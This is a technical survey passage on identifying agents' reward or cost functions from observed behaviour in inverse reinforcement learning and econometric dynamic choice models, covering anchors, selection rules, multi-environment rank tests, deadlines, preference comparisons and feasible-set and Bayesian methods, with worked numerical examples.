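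Predicting how much better or worse off the demonstrator will be is harder than predicting behaviour. A fixed subsidy causes no difficulty for either prediction. Doubling every cost has a predictable effect on behaviour, but it also doubles the unknown potential, so the change in the demonstrator's total cost depends on the anchor.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market with three levels of demand. The discount factor is 0.95, entry costs 9, leaving earns a scrap value of 10, and the firm pays a fixed cost of 5.5 in each period it operates after entering. Researchers usually have no data on these amounts and set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

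With the scrap value set to zero, the recovered entry cost is 9 − 0.95 × 10 = −0.5, which is a gain. A subsidy of 10% of the entry cost therefore works like a tax in the estimated model. With medium demand, the subsidy actually raises the firm's chance of entering from 87.5% to 90.3%, but the model predicts a slight fall to 87.3%.

Setting the fixed cost to zero gives a scrap value of 120 and an entry cost of 113.5. The error accumulates as in the café, so the scrap value is off by 5.5/0.05 = 110. The model now predicts that under the subsidy, when demand is medium, a firm already in the market will stay 0.4% of the time, while the true figure is 69.6%. Both wrong models still predict the effect of a fixed subsidy exactly.

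Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested an anchor against data. An earlier model of American farmland set the switching costs for leaving a field without crops to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues didn't need this anchor because they used land resale prices to measure what a field is worth to its owner, which is −w in the notation used here. They rejected the zeros. For a field that had crops the year before, the estimated cost averaged $2,380 an acre. Both versions of the model give the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they predict changes in opposite directions when replanting becomes more expensive. The test assumes that competition among similar buyers makes the price of land equal its value to the owner.

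Even fixed subsidies become unsafe when several agents respond to each other. As *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains, a subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behaviour, which is part of its rival's environment. For the rival, this is much like a change in the dynamics.

### Finding a credible anchor

An anchor is more convincing when there is independent reason to believe its value. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of readers of serialised fiction. Readers can quit at any point, and the model assigns quitting a payoff of zero, with no later payoffs. The equation for w then reduces to w(s) = λ log π(quit|s), so the share of readers who quit after each episode shows directly how much the rest of the story is worth to readers. This assumes that quitting has the same payoff after every episode, even one that ends on a cliffhanger.

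Other assumptions can replace an explicit anchor. In a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that running a new engine costs nothing. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that the replacement cost may vary with mileage, since an old engine has some resale value. They also note that any set of restrictions that determines the payoffs is equivalent to specifying the anchor's payoff in every state. An analyst who uses a selection rule therefore also chooses an anchor, usually without considering whether its value is plausible.

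### Maximum margin and small parameters

Ng and Russell proposed the maximum-margin rule in 2000 for exactly optimal demonstrators. It chooses the cost that makes the demonstrator's actions beat the next-best ones by the largest total margin. The costs must stay within fixed limits, since doubling them all would double the margin. The rule never selects the all-zero cost if another candidate has a positive margin. A large margin is useful for imitation because a learner can misjudge the totals slightly and still choose the demonstrated actions.

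In the three-state example, the margin is the cost of "short", minus the cost of "long", minus 0.9 times the cost of leaving B. If costs can range from −3 to 3, the largest possible margin is 8.7, with a cost of 3 for "short" and costs of −3 for "long" and for leaving B. The true costs are 3, 1 and 1, which give a margin of only 1.1. Choosing the costs with the largest margin therefore means assuming that the demonstrator's preferences are as strong as the limits allow, but an exactly optimal policy provides no evidence of that.

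Ng and Russell also penalised the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, to favour simple answers. In the example, a penalty of 0.95 per unit sets the cost of leaving B to zero but leaves the other two at 3 and −3. A penalty of 1.1 sets all three to zero. No choice of penalty gives the true costs, because a positive cost for "long" always reduces the margin and increases the penalty.

According to Rawat and Rust, Ratliff and colleagues later required a larger margin over policies that differ more from the demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so a single cost function may not make them better than every alternative by a fixed margin. Maximum margin also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which it selects the most probable reward under a prior belief that most rewards are zero.

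For soft-optimal demonstrators, whose behaviour reveals the size of the gap between routes, an engineer might choose the weights that fit the behaviour and have the smallest sum of squares. In the version of the example with a charge for every step and a surcharge for "short", whose true values are 1 and 2, the behaviour shows only that the surcharge minus 0.9 times the charge equals 1.1. The rule then gives a charge of −0.55 and a surcharge of 0.61, which would mean that the demonstrator enjoys taking steps. If the engineer counts steps in tens, making the first weight the charge for ten steps, the same rule gives a charge of −0.01 per step. The result therefore depends on the choice of units, which has no bearing on the demonstrator's preferences.

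### Few switches

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps in which the reward may change from step to step, as when someone explores at first, then looks for water and finally goes home. They assume that such changes are rare and look for the reward with the fewest changes that fits the policy.

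Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the final step. It uses binary search to find the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain, solving a set of linear equations each time. It records a switch at the start of that stretch, then repeats the process on the earlier steps. They prove that the result has the fewest possible switches and that the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

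The proof needs to show that the reward chosen for a later stretch cannot prevent an earlier stretch from being as long as possible. The printed argument changes the reward only at the last step of the earlier stretch, so the reward is no longer constant. Potential shaping fixes this by adding the same averaged potential at every step, which keeps the reward constant and can match any value the later stretch requires.

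This assumption can make the cost identifiable from the policy. In the ten-step task on the 16-square grid, the policy supplies 480 constraints, and if the cost never changes, only 64 costs are unknown. The final step reveals the differences in cost between actions, since nothing comes after it, and the step before reveals how much the demonstrator cares about which square comes next. In many environments, this is enough to determine the cost up to a constant. The policy can also show that the assumption is wrong, because most policies would require the cost to switch many times. An anchor can't be tested this way, because it can fit any soft-optimal policy.

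Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 25 squares with 5 actions, 50 steps and 5 switches, using ten different reward functions. They measured how well the recovered stretches matched the true ones with an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 on average for random guesses:

| Data | Agreement | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
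| 8,000,000 paths | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 paths | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 paths | 0.393 | 1.1 |

The algorithm found the switches perfectly with enough data, but it needed millions of paths on a tiny grid. The index measures only when the reward changed, not whether the recovered values were right.

With less data, the algorithm finds too few switches because it has to allow for errors in the estimated policy. If the demonstrator visits a state n times at a given step, each estimated probability is within

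ε = √(log(2/(1 − δ))/(2n))

of the true one with probability at least δ. For an action whose true probability is at least α, the logarithm is then off by no more than ε/(α − ε), provided that α exceeds ε. With 10,000 visits and δ = 0.9999, this allows an error of 0.05 for an action taken half the time but 0.29 for one taken a tenth of the time. The wider these margins are, the easier it is for an unchanging reward to fit. The guarantee also applies to each probability separately, and this task has 6,250 of them.

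### Few features

Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that change constantly but are always a weighted sum of the same few features, such as being at home or near water. Neither the features nor the weights are known in advance. If each column of a matrix lists the rewards at one step, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimising the rank is hard, so they instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute. They do not prove that this recovers the true reward, or even the lowest rank. Minimising the sum also favours small rewards, so it is partly another penalty on size.

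In an experiment with a home feature and a water feature, the recovered features and weights closely matched the true ones, but only after Shehab and colleagues used the true features to align the recovered ones. The method can at best find the set of all weighted sums of the features, and many other pairs of features generate the same set. An observer who did not already know the true features could not tell whether the demonstrator cares about home and water separately or about two mixtures of them.

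They also used the recovered rewards to compute policies for two new grids, one with barriers and one with squares that are hard to leave. The true reward had just two features, so the method's assumption was correct. Scores are average log-likelihoods of behaviour under the true reward, so values closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
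| From the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| From the few-features reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Original policy, carried over unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| From an earlier method for changing rewards | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| From a reward that never changes | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The reward with few features came close to the true reward on both grids. The method that assumed the demonstrator's goals stayed fixed was given the true features, but its reward did worse than keeping the old policy. The method still returned a reward even though its assumption was wrong.

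## Gathering evidence that separates the candidate costs

Anchors and selection rules substitute an assumption for missing evidence, but sometimes the observer can collect that evidence. A policy leaves one number per state undetermined because it reflects only the sum of an action's immediate cost and the value of the state it leads to. A different discount factor, different dynamics or an approaching deadline changes the value of the next state but not the immediate cost. An observer who sees behaviour before and after such a change can often work out the two separately.

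### Patient and impatient owners

In the café example, an analyst who wrongly assumed that the equipment was worthless could still reproduce the owner's behaviour perfectly. Suppose the analyst also observes an owner with the same costs but a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9:

| Discount factor | Trades when closed | Trades when open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 43% |

Let D be the soft cost-to-go of an open café minus that of a closed one. Trading leads to an open café and resting to a closed one. In a closed café, where resting costs nothing, the total for trading therefore exceeds the total for resting by the set-up cost plus γD. The percentages show that this difference is 0.42 for the patient owner and 1.80 for the impatient one:

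set-up cost + 0.9D₁ = 0.42

set-up cost + 0.5D₂ = 1.80.

We also know that resting in an open café costs both owners the same. The single-policy formula gives this cost as D − log π(rest|open) + log π(rest|closed), which is D₁ + 0.87 for the patient owner and D₂ + 0.40 for the impatient one. Setting these equal gives D₂ = D₁ + 0.47. Substituting this into the other two equations gives 0.4D₁ = −1.15, or D₁ = −2.87. The set-up cost is then 3, and resting in an open café costs −2, so the analyst can infer that the equipment sells for 2 instead of having to assume a resale price.

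A person's patience is hard to change, but a risk that the business will end has the same effect as lowering it. Suppose that after each month the landlord cancels the lease with probability 4/9, and the owner has nothing to gain or lose after a cancellation. An owner with a discount factor of 0.9 then behaves as if it were 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

### The two-environment theorem

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Let two soft-optimal demonstrators have the same cost c(s, a) and the same λ, but different discount factors, different dynamics or both. The observer knows all of these except the cost. The single-policy formula applies to each demonstrator:

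c(s, a) = w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] − λ log π₁(a|s)

c(s, a) = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] − λ log π₂(a|s).

Subtracting one from the other eliminates the cost:

(w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)]) − (w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)]) = λ log[π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)].

The observer knows the right-hand side. This is a set of linear equations, one for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. If two different solutions exist, let u₁ and u₂ be the differences between them. These differences satisfy

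u₁(s) − γ₁E₁[u₁(s′)] = u₂(s) − γ₂E₂[u₂(s′)] for every s and a.

The constants u₁ = k/(1 − γ₁) and u₂ = k/(1 − γ₂) always satisfy this equation, since they make both sides equal k. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if u₁ or u₂ is constant in every solution. Both sides of the equation then equal the same number for all states and actions. That number is the difference between the two recovered costs, so the two policies together determine the cost up to a constant.

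The condition is also necessary. If neither u₁ nor u₂ is constant, adding the left-hand side to the cost changes it by more than a constant, but both policies still fit the new cost.

### The rank test

Checking every possible pair of functions is impractical, so *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces the condition with an equivalent test that a computer can run. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. Since constants always solve the equations with a zero right-hand side, the rank of this matrix can be at most 2|S| − 1. The cost is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank reaches that maximum.

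For the patient and impatient café owners, the matrix is:

| State and action | w₁(closed) | w₁(open) | w₂(closed) | w₂(open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, trade | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Closed, rest | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Open, trade | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Open, rest | −0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The sum of the top and bottom rows equals the sum of the middle two, and the rows have no other linear dependence. The rank is therefore 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the pair passes.

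Now suppose the only states are rainy and sunny days, and each day an ice-cream seller chooses whether to open the stall. Half of all days are sunny in one town and 80% in another. The seller's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, so each state has two identical rows. The rank is 2, so the pair fails. An observer can learn how much rain adds to the cost of opening relative to staying at home, but not whether the seller dislikes rainy days as such.

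A third town would not help. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the cost when the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. Weather, customer demand and stock market movements are typical examples.

Rolland and colleagues show that when the environments differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to the condition for identifying a state-only cost from a single demonstrator. That condition is that constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action. An observer who sees the same environment with two discount factors can therefore drop the assumption of a state-only cost without any further condition on the dynamics.

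Changing the discount factor also separates the two drivers, who both correct half of any error in lane position when γ = 0.9. When γ falls to 0.5, the driver who dislikes being off-centre corrects only about 32% of the error, because the benefit of steering comes later, while the driver who dislikes departing from a habit still corrects half. Cao and colleagues prove that in linear-quadratic problems of this kind, two different discount factors are always enough to identify a quadratic cost up to a constant.

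### Pairs that nearly fail

The patient and impatient owners' discount factors differed enough for the analyst to calculate D₁ by dividing by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the impatient owner's discount factor had been 0.89, the pair would still have passed the rank test, but the analyst would have had to divide by 0.01. An error of 0.01 on the right-hand side would then have shifted the estimated resale price by 1 instead of 0.025, when the true price is 2. It takes about 40,000 months of observation to estimate the log-odds of trading in a closed café with a standard error of 0.01.

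For larger problems, Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. Singular values measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the constants. If the second smallest is close to zero, some other change in w₁ and w₂ barely affects the policies, so small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the cost.

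Estimated dynamics create a further problem, because they can make a failing pair appear to pass. In any finite record of the ice-cream seller, the share of sunny days after opening will differ slightly from the share after staying at home. The estimated matrix then has rank 3 even though the true rank is 2. Rolland and colleagues give a safeguard. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true pair passes whenever the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

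ε√(2|A|) × max(γ₁, γ₂),

where |A| is the number of actions. With 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε.

### Experiments with several demonstrators

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on the random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, where using a single policy had led to wrong rewards. They added the policy of a second demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.25, compared with 0.95 for the original. From the same six starting points, the algorithm now consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining errors, which were about a tenth of the earlier ones, to the optimiser.

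Rolland and colleagues ran the rank test on four kinds of problem:

| Problem | States | What differed between demonstrators | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 18 | Dynamics | Yes, rank 35 out of 35 in all 100 trials |
| Grid | 100 | Chance of a random move (40% or 20%), or the discount factor | Yes |
| Grid with wind | 400 | How often the wind blew in each direction | No |
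| Investing firm | 400 | Size of productivity shocks | No, rank 552 out of 799 |

The plain grid passes partly because of its walls. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so it does not have to alternate between dark and light squares, as it would if it had to move one square at each step on a chessboard. If the agent could not stay in place, changing only the discount factor would not have been enough.

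In the windy grid, adding demonstrators narrowed down the reward until there were four demonstrators, and adding more made no difference. Part of the reward cannot be identified because the wind is exogenous. The recovered reward still produced the right policy under a new pattern of wind.

The firm's productivity is exogenous too, but this explains only a small part of the shortfall from 799 to 552. The two environments also had the same rule for how investment adds to capital. A potential that depends only on capital therefore changes the cost in the same way in both, and it cannot be detected from either policy. In general, varying one part of the dynamics does not help detect potentials that depend only on a part that stays the same.

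Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. Under this assumption, the behaviour determined all three weights exactly. It also determined the reward's additive constant, because no weighted sum of these features is constant. In this case the extra demonstrators were useful only in combination with a restriction on the reward.

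### Deadlines

A single demonstrator can supply the variation if the task ends at a known time and the cost of each action stays the same throughout. The future then matters less as the deadline approaches. Suppose the café owner must stop after a fixed month and owns nothing of value afterwards:

| Month | Trades when closed | Trades when open |
|---|---|---|
| Next to last | 26% | 61% |
| Last | 5% | 18% |

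In the last month, the owner has no future to consider, so the choices in a closed café directly reveal the set-up cost of 3. One month earlier, the gap between the totals for trading and resting is 1.06, which is 1.94 less than 3. This difference equals −0.9D, where D is now the difference between an open and a closed café at the start of the last month. So D = −2.15, and the formula for the cost of resting again gives a resale price of 2.

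*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies such tasks for deterministic dynamics. With a fixed starting state, a soft-optimal demonstrator takes each path with a probability that depends on its total cost, so the observer can recover all the totals up to a constant. To recover the individual costs from these totals, Kim and colleagues count how often each path uses each state-action pair. If the counts vary enough between paths, only one set of costs, up to a constant, produces these totals.

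Cao and colleagues extended the result to random dynamics and to tasks with a known cost at the end. The last step determines the cost differences between actions, again leaving one unknown number per state. Every possible sequence of actions then gives an equation in which each state's number is multiplied by the expected discounted visits to that state.

Cao and colleagues give an example that we can picture as a house. The hall leads to the kitchen or the yard, the yard leads to the kitchen, and the kitchen leads back to the hall. Without discounting, three of the possible paths through seven rooms, starting in the hall, have these visits:

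| Path | Hall | Kitchen | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the yard twice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Through the yard once | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Never through the yard | 4 | 3 | 0 |

No row is a combination of the others, so the equations determine all three numbers, apart from the usual constant. The house has loops of two and three steps, and these lengths have no common factor. If a deterministic problem has two such loops through the starting state and the agent can reach every state, a long enough deadline makes the cost identifiable. If the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, any deadline of at least d + 1 steps is enough. The café meets this condition with d = 1, which is why two months sufficed.

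In the three-room corridor where the agent has to keep moving, by contrast, every path through seven rooms that starts from an end room visits the end rooms four times in total and the middle room three times. A surcharge on the end rooms therefore adds the same amount to every path, so the agent's choices cannot reveal it. The visits to the end rooms also come at the same times on every path, so discounting does not help, and neither would a second discount factor or a longer deadline. Cao and colleagues show that any problem with this kind of periodic structure has the same ambiguity. To be identifiable, a problem needs a time when the agent could be in any state.

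The observer must also know what each state is worth when the task ends. If the owner might keep the equipment after the last month, at an unknown value, the observer again cannot detect any potential-based shaping of the monthly costs, because subtracting Φ from the unknown final cost cancels the term left over at the end of each path. A policy that changes from month to month is also harder to observe than a stable one, because the analyst needs many separate runs and most café owners provide only one, since they close down once.

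### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design the environments doesn't have to wait for useful ones to occur. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that can choose any dynamics for a demonstrator with a state-only cost. Because the demonstrator is exactly optimal, each of the demonstrator's choices gives only an inequality, but well-chosen inequalities can locate a number as precisely as the learner wants.

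The method starts with a knockout tournament between states. For each pair, the learner lets the demonstrator stay in its current state or switch to the other, and the demonstrator chooses the lower-cost one. One environment can test many pairs at once. With 100 states, the learner finds the lowest-cost state in seven rounds and the highest-cost state in seven more.

The learner then offers a gamble in each remaining state. The demonstrator can stay there forever, or it can go to the most expensive state with probability α and otherwise to the cheapest. If it accepts the gamble, its current state must cost at least as much as the gamble does on average. The learner adjusts α by binary search and runs all 98 searches in parallel. Ten rounds locate every cost to within 0.1% of the gap between the highest and lowest costs, bringing the total for the procedure to 24 environments. The scale and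 additive constant of the costs remain unknown, and the method gives no information about a demonstrator that is indifferent between all states.

Few experimenters can teleport their subjects, so the 2016 paper also tests a learner that can only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five squares had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. In each round, the adaptive learner considered ten random mazes and picked the one expected to rule out the most candidate rewards in the worst case. The figures below are the largest error for any square:

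| Mazes observed | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One, with the best settings found | More than 5 |
| 25, chosen at random | 0.97 |
| 25, chosen adaptively | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards, so random mazes can leave the learner unable to tell a square worth 1 from an empty square. The adaptive learner reached that error after 16 mazes and was still improving after 25.

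In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the learner add known rewards instead. The demonstrator has a private reward that stays the same in every task, such as a driver's preference for courtesy, and each task adds a public reward, such as one for parking. The learner lets the demonstrator either stay in a state or leave for a reference state whose reward is zero. It varies the public reward to find the smallest one that makes the demonstrator stay. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks locate all of them to within about 0.001, however many states there are. The public reward provides a unit of measurement, so the scale is no longer unknown.

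Amin and colleagues also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each new task, and the human demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all remaining candidates and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses the rest in a new, smaller one. With d unknown rewards, the learner receives at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) corrections, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

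This guarantee limits the number of mistakes but does not ensure that the learner identifies the reward. If every task is the same, the learner makes at most one mistake and never learns the rest of the reward. It would need to know the rest only if the tasks changed, and the human would then correct its mistakes.

### Comparisons between paths

An observer can also ask people which of two paths they prefer. Skalse and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing path 1 over path 2 is

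exp(−βC₁)/(exp(−βC₁) + exp(−βC₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the total discounted costs and β, which we take as known, measures how reliable the person is. The log-odds of choosing path 1 are then β(C₂ − C₁). The observer can estimate them by asking the same question many times.

How much this reveals depends on which paths the observer may ask about. In the three-state example, comparing the complete paths "long" and "short" gives a gap of 1.1 under all the shaped costs. If the observer can ask about fragments of paths, they can compare a single step from A to B with doing nothing. With β = 1, someone for whom that step costs 1 would choose to do nothing 73% of the time. If the step cost 10, as it does after shaping with Φ(B) = 10, they would choose to do nothing more than 99.99% of the time.

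With unlimited data, the comparisons leave the following open:

| Choices | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between fragments of any length | Only the costs of steps that can never happen |
| Noisy, between complete paths | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the costs of steps that no path can include |
| Error-free, between lotteries over complete paths | The same as for noisy choices between complete paths, and the scale of the costs |

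All three kinds of choice can also determine how costs depend on the next state. On the icy track, the observer can ask whether someone would rather slip or not slip, a choice the demonstrator never gets to make.

Noisy choices between trajectory fragments reveal more about the costs than error-free ones, because mistakes become rarer as the gap between the fragments' total costs grows. A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more than an exactly optimal one for the same reason. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments, error-free choices between fragments reveal little more than the order of the costs.

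Lotteries are another way to measure the gap. Suppose a third route costs 5 in total. A person who never makes mistakes is indifferent between "short" and a gamble that gives "long" with probability 65% and the third route otherwise, since both cost 3 on average. The observer can conclude that the gap between "long" and "short" is 35% of the gap between "long" and the third route. The gambles in the 2016 tournament work the same way.

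### Combining sources

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence leaves less ambiguity than either one alone if each settles something the other leaves open. For example, soft-optimal demonstrations on the icy track determine the scale of the costs, given λ, but don't show whether the person minds slipping. Error-free choices between lotteries do show this, though they can't determine the scale.

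Combining the two sources does not reveal the potential, because neither source reveals it alone. Skalse and colleagues note that most sources have similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

With unlimited data, noisy comparisons between fragments would make demonstrations redundant, but in practice demonstrations can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. After watching the café owner, the analyst is missing only one number besides the constant. The analyst can find it by asking often enough whether the owner would rather have a month of resting with the equipment sale or without it. With β = 1, an owner who gets 2 for the equipment chooses the sale 88% of the time.

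Some additional data does not help separate the candidate costs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a model of route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips, and calls it the largest published application of IRL. A dataset that large covers many origins and destinations. But without discounting, shaping adds the same amount to every route between a given origin and destination, so trips to new destinations do not help identify the potential. This does not affect route recommendations, but it would matter for estimating how much drivers dislike a particular road.

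### Whether the cost stays the same

All these methods that use several environments assume that the demonstrators have the same cost in each, which is a strong assumption about people. Suppose the patient café owner's equipment is in fact worthless, with a set-up cost of 1.2 and a monthly profit of 0.3. This owner behaves exactly like a patient owner with the original costs. If the impatient owner does have the original costs, the analyst's equations have an exact solution in which both owners can sell their equipment for 2. The rank test passes, but the conclusion about the patient owner is wrong.

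Other violations are easier to detect. In the problem with 10 states and 5 actions, two policies give 50 equations for 20 unknowns, so if the two demonstrators have unrelated costs, the equations will almost certainly have no solution. This is consistent with the theorem of Cao and colleagues, under which the common cost is either unique up to a constant or does not exist. But with real data the equations never hold exactly, and the analyst has to decide whether the mismatch comes from different costs, different values of λ or too few observations.

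Rolland and colleagues suggest following a single demonstrator whose environment changes over time, as it constantly does in finance. Assuming the cost stays the same is more credible for one person than across different people, but the change in environment may alter the cost. On the icy track, suppose that not slipping costs 1 and slipping costs 11. When the chance of slipping rises from 20% to 50%, the expected cost of "short" rises from 3 to 6. The person's attitude to slipping has not changed, but c(s, a) has, so the theorem no longer applies. Changing only the discount factor avoids this problem.

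The necessary variation may also be missing where it would be most useful. Rawat and Rust's survey gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it. Economists who wanted to predict the effect of a lower tax estimated consumers' preferences from behaviour under the high tax alone, so they had to rely on the structure of their model.

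## Keeping the whole set of candidate costs

An observer without a second environment or a credible anchor can still answer honestly by reporting every cost that fits the data. The observer then adds further assumptions only when a decision requires them, and anyone who uses the result can see how much it depends on them.

Economists call this approach partial identification. Charles Manski developed it from around 1990 for problems such as missing survey answers. If 80% of people answer a survey and half of those say yes, then between 40% and 60% of the whole population would say yes, depending on how the other 20% would answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the same term for rewards and relates IRL to revealed preference, the practice of inferring preferences from choices. Machine learning researchers mostly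 arrived at the idea through Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) takes the set of candidate rewards from that paper and studies the set itself instead of a rule for choosing from it.

### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every cost consistent with the observed behaviour. For an exactly optimal demonstrator, a cost c is feasible if some function v of the state satisfies

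v(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action,

with equality for the actions that the demonstrator takes. These are the Bellman inequalities. The equalities make v the demonstrator's cost-to-go, and the inequalities mean that no single departure from the policy would lower the total. If no single departure helps, no series of departures helps either, so the policy is optimal.

Solving for c gives the earlier formula for exactly optimal policies, in which c is a shaping term plus a penalty for each avoided action. Metelli and colleagues also allow penalties of zero, because they do not assume the demonstrator takes every optimal action.

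Because the inequalities are linear in c and v, a linear program can find the smallest and largest values of each cost in the set. For the soft-optimal demonstrator in the three-state example, the only constraint is the gap of 1.1 between the two routes. If we also assume that every cost is between 0 and 3, the cost of "short" is at least 1.1, the cost of "long" is at most 1.9 and the cost of leaving B is at most 2.11. The true costs of 3, 1 and 1 are within these limits.

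### Estimating the set

The observer usually has to estimate the policy and the dynamics, and errors in these estimates distort the set of feasible costs. In 2021 Metelli and colleagues showed that for each feasible cost, the estimated set contains a cost that differs from it by an error with two parts. The first part comes from actions that the observer wrongly believes the demonstrator takes. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, one observation there removes this part. The second part comes from the error in the predicted average of v over the next states.

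Every cost in the estimated set must also be close to a truly feasible one. Otherwise an observer could pass the test by reporting every possible cost.

Their algorithm, TRAVEL, decides where to collect data when the user plans to apply the cost in a known new environment. In each round, it picks a cost from the current set, finds the policies that are nearly optimal under that cost in the new environment, and samples the states and actions where errors could most affect those policies. In a chain of 6 states with 10 actions, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed. Its guarantee assumes that every cost that fits the demonstrator in the old environment also fits in the new one, which excludes much of the difficulty that shaping causes.

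Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the error in the whole set by the Hausdorff distance. To calculate it, we find the member of either set that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the other set, and take that distance. They proved that when the observer can query any state and action, the number of samples needed is of order

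H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²,

where H is the number of steps in the task, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. Uniform sampling achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors. For a ten-step task on the grid of 16 squares and 4 moves, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 120 million samples, leaving out constant factors.

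Restricting the costs can make the set harder to estimate. Suppose a demonstrator's cost depends only on the state, and the demonstrator prefers a gamble with a 50.1% chance of state X and a 49.9% chance of state Y to a fair coin toss between them. X must then cost no more than Y. If the observer estimates the chance of X as 49.9%, the observer will instead conclude that Y costs no more than X. With costs limited to the range from −1 to 1, the true set contains a cost of −1 for X and 1 for Y, and the nearest member of the estimated set differs from it by 1. Metelli and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a tiny error in the dynamics can cause a large error in the set. The same can happen if the observer requires costs to stay constant over time or requires a minimum margin between actions. Without such restrictions, small errors in the dynamics cause only small errors in the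 set.

### Learning speed and the ambiguity

Far less data is enough when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error in the weights by the curvature of the function that the method minimises. In the version of the three-state example with a charge for every step and a surcharge for "short", and with λ = 1, the squared error is

0.19 × (error in the surcharge − 0.9 × error in the charge)².

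An estimate of 10 and 10.1 has no error by this measure, because it gives the same behaviour as the true values of 1 and 2. An estimate of 1 and 3 has an error of 0.19. In general, the curvature is zero in exactly the directions that we cannot infer from behaviour.

With deterministic dynamics and a correct model, the expected squared error approaches λd/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and d is the number of independent combinations of weights that can be identified from behaviour. Here d = 1, so 1,000 demonstrations determine the gap of 1.1 to within about 0.07. More data therefore quickly narrows the feasible set in the directions that can be identified from behaviour, but does not shrink it in the others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on the λd/n rate by more than a constant factor. For random dynamics, they leave open whether any practical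 algorithm achieves the best possible rate.

### A probability for each cost

The feasible set does not rank its members, even if some are much more plausible than others. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that describes the observer's beliefs before seeing any actions. They update it with each observed action to get a posterior distribution, assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational.

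Nobody can calculate this posterior directly for problems of any size, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Start with a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a slightly different reward function, and update the policy if it is no longer optimal.
3. Move to the new reward function if it is more probable, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. Then return to step 2.

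The rewards that the walk visits eventually follow the posterior. Updating the old policy is much faster than solving each problem from scratch. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation further by sampling Q-values and calculating the rewards from them.

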